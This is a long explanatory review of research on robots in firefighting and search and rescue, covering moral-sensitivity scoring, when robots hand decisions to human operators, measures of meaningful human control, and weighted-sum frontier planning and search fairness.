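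The prediction of −0.44 suggests that a straight line is the wrong shape, although the small overshoot does little harm by itself because a robot would treat −0.44 and 0 alike. Both described rescue cases had exactly 30 minutes to collapse, so the slope of −0.050 per minute must come entirely from cases that raters altered themselves. The line could therefore be reasonable at 30 minutes and quite wrong at 80. A regression for ordered categories, which predicts the probability of each rating from 0 to 6, would at least stay within the scale.

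### Why the odd results might arise

One explanation is that people rated how hard the choice was rather than how much was at stake. This fits the effect of heat. Sending firefighters in is fairly safe well below the limit and, under the survey's guidelines, too dangerous well above it. Near the limit, the guidelines give no clear answer, so someone has to use judgement. The same explanation may also account for the lower scores when a victim is close to the fire source, if raters thought such a rescue was clearly ruled out.

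The same explanation fits the deployment formula less well. Choosing a deployment is surely at least as hard when nobody knows whether anyone is inside as when there is certainly one victim, yet the unknown case scores 0.89 points lower. The lower score makes more sense if people were thinking about stakes, because an unknown number of victims might turn out to be zero. Raters may have interpreted "morally sensitive" differently from one decision to the next, or they may have differed from each other throughout.

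To find out whether people are rating stakes or difficulty, researchers could ask about each separately, using cases where one is high and the other is low. Rescuing a child trapped behind an unlocked door in a cool corridor involves high stakes but an easy choice. If people call this case highly sensitive, they are rating stakes. A choice between two equally good routes to an empty storeroom would test a hard choice with little at stake.

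The survey's method may also explain why several victims add so little. The described deployment cases had either no people or an unclear number, so "one" and "several" could enter the data only when raters altered a case. A rater who had given the empty building a 0 might have added one person to bring it above 4, while another might have added five. If the analysis recorded both answers as the same rating, one victim and several would come out almost equal however much people cared about the difference. A recorded rating of about 5 would fit the predictions of 5.18 and 5.20. Verhagen and colleagues do not explain how they turned "greater than 4" into a rating, so this is a guess, but researchers could easily check it by asking new raters to rate buildings with one, three and ten victims directly.

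A more general weakness of altered cases is that they reflect people's theories about what matters, which may differ from how people react to a complete situation. A person asked what would make a situation more sensitive will change the features that seem important, in the direction that seems worse. The answers may also repeat what people have just read. For example, in the choice between extinguishing and evacuating, the highest-scoring combination is fast smoke with an unknown fire source, which is the exception given in the guideline text.

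The direct ratings alone cannot correct this. If everyone saw the same two versions of a decision, their ratings provide only one comparison. When the people, the smoke and the fire source all differ between the two versions, that comparison can't show which of them changed the rating. Separate weights for the features have to come from the alterations.

Chance is a simpler explanation for the half-point gap between one victim and several in the locate-the-source formula. The 1,153 data points are split among four decisions, about 290 each if evenly divided, and then among several categories within each decision. If only 20 raters altered that case to include several victims, a few unusual answers could move the coefficient by half a point. A standard error for the gap, which estimates how much it would vary if other people had answered, would help to judge this. A gap of 0.50 would be unremarkable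 if the standard error were 0.4, but would need some other explanation if it were 0.1.

The formulas also lack interaction terms, which allow the effect of one feature to depend on another. Without them, heat above the limit lowers the locate-the-source score by 0.61 whether or not victims are inside. People's ratings might not follow this pattern. For example, extreme heat might raise their ratings by 0.5 when victims are inside, because both victims and crew are at risk, and lower them by 1.7 when the building is empty, because nobody would seriously consider sending a crew in. If the two kinds of case were equally common, the average effect would be −0.6, which is close to the printed coefficient but far from the effect in either case.

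Testing this would require ratings for many combinations of features. Four categories of victims, three temperatures and three collapse times make 36 cases, which is too many for one person, but each rater could see a random selection. Researchers could then fit the formula with and without interaction terms and compare how well each version predicts ratings left out of the fitting. This design would also give every category plenty of direct ratings, which would show whether the oddities came from chance or from the alterations.

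### How well the formulas fit

Verhagen and colleagues describe the four regressions as statistically significant, but a formula can predict ratings better than chance and still predict them badly. Researchers usually summarise fit by the share of the variation in ratings that a formula accounts for. With this much data, a formula that accounted for only 15 per cent would be significant but nearly useless for predicting a single rating. The 2025 paper does not report this share alongside the formulas, and it gives no standard errors. Verhagen's dissertation, published in April 2026, reprints the same coefficients and also omits both.

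The significance tests may also overstate the strength of the evidence. Ordinary regression treats every data point as independent, but here 54 people each supplied about 21. If one person thinks everything about a fire is extremely sensitive, that view affects all their answers. A regression can account for this by giving each rater a personal baseline, but Verhagen and colleagues mention no such adjustment.

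The researchers wanted formulas that were reasonable, easy to interpret and good enough for an experiment on how robots and people share decisions, not a definitive model of moral sensitivity. The formulas serve that purpose, and their simplicity makes flaws easier to find. Anyone with a pocket calculator can discover that ten victims count the same as one, whereas the same flaw could go unnoticed for years in a large neural network. For a robot at a real fire, though, the coefficients would need to be estimated again, with firefighters among the raters.

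### A score without a verdict

Even a perfect formula of this kind would predict only how grave people find a decision, not which option is right. In two versions of the hot office building, the building will stand for another 40 minutes, the heat is above the limit and the victim is far from the fire source, so the rescue formula gives 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 for both. But in only one version, the robot has already put out a large fire, so a firefighter can enter safely. The right decision therefore differs between the two versions, but the score is the same because the formula has no term for fires already extinguished.

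The score also hides disagreement among raters. A prediction of 3.5 could mean that everyone found a decision moderately sensitive, or that half the raters gave it 1 and the other half 6. People can also give the same rating for opposing reasons. One person may give the rescue a 6 because they find it unthinkable to leave an injured man to die, and another because they find it unthinkable to order a firefighter into that heat.

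## Using the score to decide whether robot or human decides

A score that measures how grave a decision is can help settle who should make it, even if the score doesn't show which option is right. The simulated firefighting robots used their scores this way. Under this arrangement, called dynamic task allocation, decisions move between robot and human during a mission, depending on the situation.

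The idea is older than the Rotterdam simulation. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) doubted that engineers would soon build a machine able to make proper moral decisions in every situation. They proposed sharing the work within a team, with separate tasks for recognising that a situation is morally sensitive, making the decision and explaining it. A machine may be fit for one of these tasks but not the others.

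### From a score to a decision

The robots that Verhagen and colleagues built went through the same steps at each decision:

1. The robot predicts the moral sensitivity with its regression formula.
2. It passes the decision to the human if the prediction is above its allocation threshold, and otherwise keeps it.
3. It sends the human a message that gives the situation, the two options, the predicted score and who is to decide.
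4. The human can override this allocation, either by taking over a decision the robot has kept or by handing back one it has passed on.

When a robot kept a decision, it followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible. The score had no influence on which option it chose.

Under dynamic task allocation, the operator mostly watches and steps in when necessary. This takes less of the operator's attention, but it is safe only if the operator steps in at the right moments.

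### Meaningful human control

The purpose of passing on grave decisions is to keep the robot under meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons and later spread to other machines that act on their own. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it, which Verhagen and colleagues adopted in their 2024 paper:

- Tracking: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
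- Tracing: at least one person who designs the system or works with it has a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour, abilities and possible effects, so that others can trace what it does back to that person.

A robot can meet one condition and fail the other. A robot whose formula does not account for a victim's shout about a child in the next room fails the tracking condition, even if its operator understands exactly why it carries on as before. A robot fails the tracing condition if its operator believes it hands over every dangerous decision to a human when it makes many of them itself, and nobody else involved understands the robot any better.

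The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that only tracing can determine who is responsible. Because a child's presence is a fact, it is a reason for everybody, so a robot's response to it does not single out any one person as responsible for the robot. This is a good argument about responsibility, but tracking still matters for the child. Even so, the measure of control in the 2025 experiment came from a method that scores only tracing.

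### Where the thresholds came from

The 54 people who rated the fire situations also rated how comfortable they would feel if the robot made each decision, from −3 (extremely uncomfortable) to +3 (extremely comfortable). Verhagen and colleagues fitted a line that predicts comfort from moral sensitivity and looked for the point where it crosses zero. They report only that point, 4.2, but an invented line shows the method:

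comfort = 2.1 − (0.5 × moral sensitivity)

Comfort is +1.1 at a sensitivity of 2, zero at 4.2 and −0.9 at 6. On average, people are comfortable with the robot deciding only when sensitivity is below 4.2.

The researchers treated 4.2 as the appropriate threshold, but neither robot used it. They wanted to compare a robot that kept too few decisions with one that kept too many, so they chose 3.5 and 5.0, which are roughly equally far from 4.2 and easy to remember. The formulas then divide decisions between robot and human as follows:

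| Situation | Predicted score | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send firefighters to locate the fire source; 120 minutes to collapse, heat near the limit, number of victims unclear | 3.45 | robot decides | robot decides |
| The same, but with several victims known to be inside | 4.44 | human decides | robot decides |
| Send a firefighter to rescue a victim; 40 minutes to collapse, heat above the limit, victim far from the fire source | 4.47 | human decides | robot decides |
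| The same, but with 25 minutes to collapse | 5.22 | human decides | human decides |

The third case is the hot office from the previous section. The less autonomous robot asks the human whether to send a firefighter in, while the more autonomous one decides itself and waits to see if the human objects. In such a rescue, the more autonomous robot starts to hand the decision to the human only when 29 minutes are left. The first case is more surprising because, by the published formula, even the less autonomous robot decides for itself whether to send firefighters into a burning building. The score is 0.05 below the threshold for asking the human.

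A threshold based on comfort is attractive because people are unlikely to accept a robot that makes decisions they find disturbing, but comfort isn't evidence about who would decide better. People may be comfortable with a robot that decides badly, or uncomfortable with one that decides better than an exhausted officer. An average of zero can also mean that half the raters are content and half are appalled. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute truth about when a robot should hand over a decision, and they present 4.2 as a human judgement that is at least not arbitrary.

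### The experiment with two robots

The researchers recruited the 72 participants from their university and personal contacts. Each participant worked with both robots, in two tasks of up to 15 minutes. One minute on the building's clock lasted six seconds of real time. The researchers varied the order of the robots and swapped their names, Brutus and Titus, so that neither the order nor the names could explain a difference in the results.

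| | Threshold 3.5 | Threshold 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the human | 70.62% | 18.58% |
| Moral trust, from 0 to 7 | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in the robot's ability, from 0 to 7 | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Measured human control, from 0 to 100% | 50.58% | 46.90% |

Moral trust, the average of ratings for words such as "ethical" and "sincere", was significantly higher for the less autonomous robot, and so was measured control. Participants also reported more agreement with that robot's allocations and overrode them less often. Trust in the robots' ability did not differ significantly, which is unsurprising because both robots searched and fought fires in the same way.

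Only 38 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed a difference between the robots, although one passed almost four times as many decisions to the operator as the other. This casts doubt on whether the tracing condition was met, because an operator who does not notice how much a robot decides by itself can hardly understand its behaviour properly. The reported statistics imply about 13 decisions per task, so participants had little time to see a pattern, but a real operator might have no more time with a new robot before a serious fire.

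Of the 38 participants who noticed the difference, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement to more autonomy. The trust and agreement figures, which cover all 72 participants, support this, but only 22 participants both noticed the difference and said they preferred the less autonomous robot.

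More involvement did not lead to more rescues. Participants saved between 82 and 100 per cent of the victims, with no significant difference between the robots. But the simulation was a poor test of this, because most participants saved everyone and firefighters sent into too much heat always turned back unharmed. It can show how people react to a robot that shares decisions with them, but not whether sharing decisions saves lives.

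The more autonomous robot kept many decisions that, by the researchers' threshold of 4.2, a human should have made. Participants took back an average of only about 27 per cent of these. They evidently differed a great deal, as the standard deviation was 30 percentage points. Each person probably met only a few such decisions, which would add to the spread.

Verhagen and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that people struggled to act on their responsibility. Interviews with 22 participants suggest another reason, since those who left decisions with the robot mostly said they trusted it and found it competent, predictable and ethical. Leaving a decision to a machine that follows the fire service's guidelines may be sensible for someone with no firefighting experience, but it is less reassuring in an operator whom the fire service would hold responsible for the result.

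### Measuring control by its weakest part

The control score combines five components:

| Component | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|
| Exercise of control | seven survey statements, for example about time pressure and keeping an overview |
| Involvement | factual questions about the fire and the victims, asked while the task was paused |
| Understanding of the robot | factual questions about what the robot had done and when it would pass on a decision |
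| Interaction with the robot | the share of allocations to which the participant responded correctly, using 4.2 as the standard |
| Understanding of moral responsibility | two survey questions about how responsible the participant and the robot were for bad outcomes |

The researchers converted each component to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the lowest as the control score. For example, a participant with component scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 has a control score of 0.5, although the average is 0.7. If the second component rose from 0.8 to 1, the average would rise to 0.74, but the control score would stay at 0.5.

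Taking the minimum makes sense because an operator who understands the robot perfectly but has no time to intervene is not in control of it. A weighted sum would let extra understanding make up for the lack of time.

The drawback is that the result depends heavily on the component with the harshest scale. Understanding of the robot was the lowest component in 39 per cent of cases, more than any other. Participants answered only eight questions about it per task, so each answer counted for 12.5 percentage points. Average control differed between the two robots by 3.7 points, less than a third of the points for one answer.

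The interaction component also works differently for the two robots. A participant working with the more autonomous robot could lose points by failing to take back a decision that scored 4.2 or more. This could not happen with the less autonomous robot, because it never kept a decision that scored above 3.5. Interaction was the lowest component in 19 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and in 1 per cent with the other. Some of the less autonomous robot's advantage in measured control therefore comes from how control is defined. Recalculating the scores without this component would show how much.

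Exercise of control was the lowest component in 26 per cent of cases with the less autonomous robot, compared with 12 per cent with the more autonomous one, probably because having more decisions to make put people under more time pressure and made it harder to keep an overview. Verhagen and colleagues suspect that people would not like a robot that left nearly every decision to them either, but they did not test one.

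The responsibility component raises a smaller doubt. It averages a participant's answers about their own responsibility and the robot's, which makes sense only if the researchers first reverse-scored the answer about the robot. Otherwise, blaming the robot more would raise the human's control score. The paper does not mention reverse-scoring.

### Hits, misses and what the experts thought

Before the experiment, Verhagen and colleagues discussed with five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science how to measure control. The experts found the weakest-component method useful, but they wanted to see all the component scores because information is lost in the final number. They also saw control as a matter of degree and objected to setting a minimum score for sufficient control.

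An example in the 2024 paper shows why the separate scores matter. An overloaded operator may get a final score of 0 and an inexperienced one may get 2. Despite the worse score, the overloaded operator may have only one problem, such as too many messages to respond to in time, which engineers could fix by making the robot send fewer. The inexperienced operator may have a poor understanding of both the robot and their own responsibility, and need a lot of training.

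The group also discussed a scheme for classifying how an operator responds when the robot keeps a decision:

| | Situation is morally sensitive | Situation is not morally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator takes the decision back | hit | false alarm |
| Operator leaves it with the robot | miss | correct rejection |

Suppose a robot keeps 50 decisions, of which 10 are in fact morally sensitive. The operator takes back 15 decisions, including 6 of the 10 sensitive ones. The hit rate is 6/10, or 60 per cent. The true discovery rate, the share of interventions that were necessary, is 6/15, or 40 per cent.

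Two of the experts considered the hit rate much more important, because an operator who intervenes unnecessarily is still aware and responsible. This is reasonable for a single decision, but during a long search, nine unnecessary interventions take up attention that the operator may need for the next necessary one, so false alarms can cause misses. The 27 per cent from the later experiment is in effect a hit rate, with a predicted score of 4.2 or more as a proxy for actual moral sensitivity.

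The reason for a miss also matters. All five experts thought that a miss caused by overload indicated a lack of meaningful human control, since the job demanded more than a person could reasonably do. One expert argued that operators should not be held responsible if they had no means of knowing that a situation was morally sensitive. It is then unclear whether the designer is responsible or nobody is.

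### Whether explanations help

Participants in the 2025 experiment saw one of three kinds of message. One gave only the basic information listed in step 3. Another added a chart showing how much each feature contributed to the score. The third added the possible good and bad consequences of both options.

The chart starts from an average prediction and shows how far each feature moves the score up or down. In the rescue formula, each additional minute before collapse lowers the score by 0.050. If the average case had 60 minutes left, a case with 40 would gain −0.050 × (40 − 60) = 1 point from time. The chart explains why the robot predicted a particular score, but not what may happen to the victim or the firefighter.

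People who saw the possible consequences overrode the robots more often than the other two groups did, mainly by making decisions themselves. The overall link between explanation and behaviour was weak, but with the more autonomous robot the difference grew once the predicted score passed 4.1. The other two groups took back decisions at much the same rate whatever the score. This is encouraging, because if the explanation had merely alarmed people, they would have taken back trivial decisions just as readily. One participant who saw the consequences explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

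The explanations had no significant effect on trust or on measured control. The researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the study, knowing how the simulated fires would develop. A robot in a real building would have to predict them itself, and a list that left out one serious risk could make an operator less likely to intervene.

Two bachelor's theses from Delft tested other explanations in similar simulations, each with 40 students in two groups. Wu (2024), in *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork for firefighting*, added contrastive explanations, which describe what would have changed the robot's choice of who decides. For the hot office and a threshold of 5.0, one such explanation could be that the robot would have passed the decision to a human if 29 minutes had been left instead of 40. Trust in the robot's ability rose from 5.38 to 5.82, but moral trust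 did not change significantly. Students who saw these explanations overrode 1.6 per cent of the robot's decisions, compared with 6 per cent in the other group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

If that difference is real, contrastive explanations and lists of consequences have opposite effects on people's willingness to leave decisions with the robot. More trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. An explanation that makes a threshold easier to understand may also make it seem more authoritative than it should, since the threshold was fitted to people's comfort.

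In *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time*, Ibanez (2024) tested explanations that became less detailed as the task went on, on the theory that experienced operators need less detail. These explanations had no significant effect on supervision or trust. However, a study with 20 people per group can usually detect only large effects, and 15 minutes is little time to gain experience, so the idea may still be worth testing with operators who use a robot for months.

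### Three ways to share decisions in a hospital

Hospital triage offers a comparison with other ways of dividing decisions. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked seven health professionals to assign simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, a ward or home treatment. There were too few beds, and patients deteriorated while they waited. The professionals first worked alone and then tried three designs:

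- Advice: the machine gives information and a recommendation, and the human makes every decision.
- Dynamic task allocation: the machine decides the ordinary cases and passes on the morally sensitive ones, and the human can change the allocation.
- Supervised autonomy: the machine decides every case using priorities that the human stated beforehand, and the human can only watch.

Under dynamic task allocation, the machine gave each patient a priority score and passed the decision to the human when two patients had equal scores and only one bed was left. It did not predict how sensitive a case would seem to people. The trigger detects one particular conflict, so a doctor can easily see why a case has arrived. But it misses all other kinds of moral problem, including unfair priority scores.

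Most of the professionals preferred the advice design, and six of the seven liked supervised autonomy least. They did not feel that stating their priorities beforehand gave them control. Dynamic task allocation was faster, and one professional left patients with the machine so that they would get care sooner. But five found it hard to keep an overview, because a bed the machine filled was no longer free for their own patients. Firefighting robots would cause the same difficulty, because a robot that decides to contain the fire first uses up minutes the human may have been counting on for a rescue.

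The professionals valued the explanations afterwards but hardly read them during the task. One complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Some also trusted the machine too much. When its advice differed from their own opinion, many changed their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", although the advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts.

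Seven participants are too few to show how common such reactions are, and they all tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their opinions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, ran a larger version with 21 people who had no medical training, and varied the order of the three designs. They measured three kinds of control: whether participants felt in control, whether decisions complied with ethical guidelines, and whether decisions matched participants' own moral values.

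Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs, even though the machine made every decision in one of them. Compliance with the guidelines did differ, and was best when human and machine divided the patients. The machine's programmed rules cannot explain this on their own, because compliance was no better when the machine handled every patient than when people worked alone. Asking people how much control they feel they have is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether their control achieves its purpose.

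Compliance is imperfect evidence too. One experienced ambulance nurse had judged in advance which decisions were acceptable for each patient, without considering how many beds were free. Some participants may have broken a guideline on purpose, perhaps sending a very sick but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive care bed for someone in worse condition. The measure would count this as a failure of control, although it may show more thought than following the guideline.

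The attempt to measure moral control failed. The researchers asked participants whether age, gender, family situation and profession should affect who gets a bed, and checked whether their decisions matched their answers. They did not match in any design, even when participants worked alone and were free to follow their own values. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that direct questions do not make people reflect deeply enough. The same problem could affect the firefighting robots, whose scores and thresholds also come from survey answers.

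### Decisions the human never sees

The right to override a robot is useful only if the operator knows that there is something to override. Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) point out that both too much and too little work can keep the operator from knowing this. An overloaded operator loses track of the situation, and one with nothing to do becomes distracted or drowsy, so in both cases the robot ends up making a moral decision by default.

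Even an alert operator can miss a decision that the robot doesn't flag. In the firefighting simulation, the robot sent a message with a score for four kinds of decision, but not for the choice of which office to search next, even though that choice determined who waited longest for help. An experiment that counts only responses to the robot's messages cannot record when an operator misses such a choice.

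A wrong measurement can also keep a decision from reaching the operator. Suppose a robot has to choose between continuing the search and containing the fire, with 90 minutes until the building collapses and a known fire source. If one victim is inside, the formula predicts a score of 5.18, and both robots hand the decision to the operator. If the robot misses that victim and records the building as empty, the predicted score is 0.55. Both robots then keep the decision and send the operator a message with a reassuringly low score. A chart of feature contributions would not reveal the mistake, because it would correctly show how each feature contributed to a score calculated from wrong data.

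The operator could discover the error only from another source, such as a camera image or a neighbour who knows that someone is still inside. It would help if the robot recorded the number of victims as unknown until it had searched thoroughly. The prediction would then be 4.29, so the robot with a threshold of 3.5 would ask the human, while the one with a threshold of 5.0 would still decide for itself.

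## Choosing where to go by a weighted sum

The simulated firefighting robots always went to the nearest unexplored office without asking the operator. A robot could instead score every possible destination and go to the highest-scoring one. Kevin Farias and colleagues (2026) designed such a score for a simulated four-legged robot in *Situation Aware Frontier Prioritization for Quadruped Search and Rescue*.

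### The formula

The robot maps a building as it walks. At each planning step it lists its frontiers, the boundaries between space it has explored and space it has not, and gives each one a score:

J = (w_I × I) + (w_O × O) + (w_R × R) − (w_T × T) − (w_D × D)

Each w is a fixed weight. The other letters stand for features of the frontier:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | information gain | how much going there should add to the map |
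| O | observation deficit | how poorly the robot has observed the area so far |
| R | rescue relevance | how strong and how close the possible signs of victims are |
| T | terrain penalty | how difficult or risky the ground is |
| D | travel cost | how far the robot has to walk |

Rescue relevance has its own formula:

R = sum of s × exp(−d² / 2σ²) over all tentative detections of victims

Here s is the confidence attached to a detection, d is its straight-line distance from the frontier, and σ (written σ_R in the paper) determines how quickly a detection loses influence with distance. Suppose σ is 2 metres and the robot has one detection with a confidence of 0.5. A frontier 2 metres away from it gets 0.5 × exp(−4/8), or about 0.30, and a frontier 4 metres away gets about 0.07.

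Farias and colleagues present the weighted sum as a planning method and do not discuss ethics, but it settles several moral questions. The ratio of w_R to w_I determines how strongly the robot favours people it may have detected over people it has not detected. The travel cost favours victims near the robot, and the terrain penalty counts against anyone lying in the worst-damaged part of the building. No term represents urgency, so detecting someone who is bleeding heavily adds no more to the sum than an equally confident detection of someone sitting up and waving.

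Adding up detections is also a choice, and it makes five detections with a confidence of 0.1 count as much as one with a confidence of 0.5 at the same distance. Because d is a straight-line distance, a victim behind a wall raises the score of a frontier even though the robot may not be able to reach the victim from there.

### What the simulation found

The researchers compared their score with three simpler methods: going to the nearest frontier, going where the map would grow most (information gain), and avoiding risky or uncertain areas. All four used the same simulated robot and time limit. The easy scenario had one victim and little clutter, while the complex one had two victims, more clutter and more competing routes. They ran each method 20 times in each scenario.

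| Method | Runs completed, easy | Runs completed, complex | Average time to first victim, complex | Victims found in both scenarios, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 15 | 20 | 349 s | 55 |
| Information gain | 19 | 14 | 459 s | 50 |
| Nearest frontier | 17 | 18 | 326 s | 53 |
| Risk-aware | 17 | 19 | 344 s | 56 |

The last column is calculated from the average number of victims per run. Farias and colleagues conclude that the new score is most useful in cluttered buildings where the best route is unclear. Their results support this when the new score is compared with information gain. If the two methods were equally reliable in the complex scenario, all six failures would occur with information gain in only about one in 100 such experiments. But the new score led to 20 completed runs and the risk-aware method to 19, and a difference of one run is no evidence of an advantage.

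The new score did worst in the easy scenario, where the robot failed to find the only victim in a quarter of its runs. Across both scenarios, the risk-aware method found one more victim. The ranking depends heavily on the layout, and two invented layouts are a poor guide to real buildings, so this total is not enough to judge which method is better overall. The nearest-frontier method also reached its first victim 23 seconds sooner in the complex scenario, though that average leaves out two runs in which it apparently found nobody.

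The paper links to its code but does not report the five weights, σ or the scaling of the features, and it does not test other values. The published results therefore cannot show whether 20 out of 20 depends on one favourable choice of values. They also do not show that rescue relevance made the difference, because the methods differ in several ways. Running the same score with w_R set to zero would test this directly.

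### Two corridors and an exchange rate

This example uses invented numbers to show how the weights affect the choice of corridor. Every feature is scored from 0 to 1. Corridor A has a faint sign of a victim (the 0.30 calculated above), but rubble covers its floor. Corridor B has a clear floor and more unexplored space, but no sign of a victim.

| | I | O | R | T | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
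| Corridor B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With a weight of 2 for rescue relevance and 1 for everything else, the scores are

A: 0.4 + 0.5 + (2 × 0.3) − 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.2

B: 0.7 + 0.5 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8

The robot goes to corridor B. If w_R rises to 4, both corridors score 0.8, and at 5 corridor A wins with 1.1. An extra 0.1 points of rescue relevance offsets 0.4 points of terrain penalty at a weight of 4, but only 0.2 at a weight of 2. A designer who chooses 3 has decided that this faint sign of a person does not outweigh the rubble, the longer route and the smaller gain in information, perhaps without having thought about such a case.

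The choice of σ can have the same effect, which someone checking only the weights would miss. If σ is 4 metres instead of 2, the same detection gives corridor A a rescue relevance of 0.44, and the robot goes there even with w_R at 3.

Designers can also estimate weights from what experts do. Lodel, Wilde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search*, let a simulated robot explore while an expert occasionally sent it to a different frontier. Each correction implies that the expert preferred that frontier to all the others available. A program finds the weights that make the corrections most likely, while allowing for some mistakes by the expert. For example, if two frontiers differ by 0.1 in score, the model gives the expert a 68 per cent chance of choosing the higher-scoring one.

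With the learned weights, the robot searched unfamiliar simulated homes for a bed. In half the runs, its path was at most 64 per cent as long as that of a planner designed only to cover new ground. As few as 23 corrections produced a clear improvement. However, the "expert" was a program that chose frontiers by a similar formula, which probably made its choices easier to learn than a firefighter's.

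Lodel and colleagues also learned a weight for covering new ground, but they discarded it and set the balance between promising places and everywhere else by hand. This lets an operator rely less on the learned weights when they seem doubtful. In a rescue, though, this balance would also determine how long people in unexpected places wait, and it would no longer be based on the expert's corrections.

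### Units and overlapping features

A weight only has meaning relative to the unit of the quantity it multiplies. In the corridor example, suppose a travel cost of 1 stands for 50 metres, so corridor A is 25 metres away and corridor B is 15. If a programmer enters metres directly and keeps the weight at 1, corridor A scores −24.3 and corridor B −13.9. Distance now dominates the scores, and the sign of a victim would change the robot's choice only if w_R exceeded 36.

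British government guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), deals with this by "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the gap between the worst and best options on each feature matters. A family buying a car may care a great deal about safety, but if all the cars are equally safe, safety should have little weight in their choice.

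Scaling terrain penalties and victim evidence is difficult for a robot because its options change whenever it turns a corner. If its program rescales the terrain penalty each time so that the best current option gets 0 and the worst gets 1, two almost identical floors with penalties of 0.10 and 0.12 would get 0 and 1 when they were the only options. Rescaling victim evidence in the same way would turn a detection of 0.05 into a 1 whenever it was the only detection. It is safer to fix each scale before the mission and choose the weights by comparing whole ranges, for example by asking whether reaching a victim detected with certainty is worth crossing the worst rubble the robot can manage.

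Related features cause a different problem, double counting. Information gain and observation deficit both tend to be high for a large unexplored hall, so the sum may count much the same fact twice in the hall's favour. In the example, both corridors had an observation deficit of 0.5. If the deficits instead matched the corridors' information gains of 0.4 and 0.7, corridor B's advantage would grow, and the choice would flip at a w_R of 5 instead of 4.

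Removing one of the two features can be a mistake, since observation deficit can also send the robot back to a room it has only glanced into. Some statistical methods adjust weights for such overlaps automatically, as *A Community EcoHealth Index from EnviroAtlas Ecosystem Services Metrics* does for environmental measures. But correlations between features don't measure how much each matters morally, so a designer would still have to check the resulting exchange rates.

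The British guidance also recommends varying the weights to see whether the ranking changes. In its invented example, raising one criterion's weight from 50 to 60 per cent and lowering two others by 5 percentage points each swaps first and second place. Researchers could test a rescue robot the same way by raising and lowering each weight by a fifth and counting how many of its choices change.

### Very bad values and missing compromises

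In a sum, good values on some features can hide a terrible value on another. Suppose a third corridor has a floor that is about to give way, so its terrain penalty is 1, the maximum. It also has an information gain of 0.9, an observation deficit of 0.8, a rescue relevance of 0.3 and a travel cost of 0.2. With the original weights, it scores

0.9 + 0.8 + (2 × 0.3) − 1 − 0.2 = 1.1

This score is higher than those of the other two corridors, so the robot walks onto the failing floor. Raising the terrain weight to 5 would keep it off that floor, but it would also avoid slightly rough ground, because a terrain penalty of 0.2 would then lower the score by a full point.

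The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes a common remedy, which is to set absolute limits and eliminate options that fail them before calculating any totals. A hard constraint on terrain would keep the robot off the failing floor, but it would also exclude any victim beyond that floor from the search, so the robot should at least report the excluded corridor to its operator.

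Weighted sums can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a robot has three routes to a victim, and the designer rates danger and delay from 0 to 10, where lower is better:

| Route | Danger | Delay | Sum, equal weights | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and safe | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Fast and dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Middle | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

No positive weights make the robot choose the middle route. The slow and fast routes average 5 on each measure, so whatever the weights, at least one of them has a lower total than the middle route. An officer who wanted to avoid both extreme danger and extreme delay could not get the robot to take the middle route by adjusting the weights.

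Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, demonstrated this with simulated robots that had to balance short paths against keeping away from obstacles. They proposed judging each path by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum, which selects the middle route here. With suitable weights, this method can find every path that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. However, finding the best path on a large map can take far more computation, and smaller costs are used only to break ties. The designer must still find the right weights, which is generally impossible in advance, according to *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026).

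### Who gets found

The number of people found does not show who they are. To examine this, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *Fair navigation planning*, simulated a drone searching Oxford after a disaster. The drone started from the central fire station and had to return there to recharge. The researchers used the 2011 census to estimate the number, age, ethnicity and gender of the people living along each route. "Found" therefore means that the drone passed over the area where someone lived, not that it detected them.

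The drone thoroughly searched about one square kilometre around the station, which seems efficient because the centre is densely populated. Many residents there are students, so more than half of the people it found were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15 per cent of the city's population. Older people lived farther out and were more scattered, so the drone was less likely to find them, although they might not survive as long without help.

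The researchers then used an algorithm that looks for routes that best combine finding many people with matching the age distribution of the whole city. On these routes, 17 to 22 per cent of the people found were aged 20 to 24. The route that found the most people found slightly more than the thorough search did, so the original bias did not make the search more efficient. Beyond that point, matching the city's age distribution more closely meant finding fewer people.

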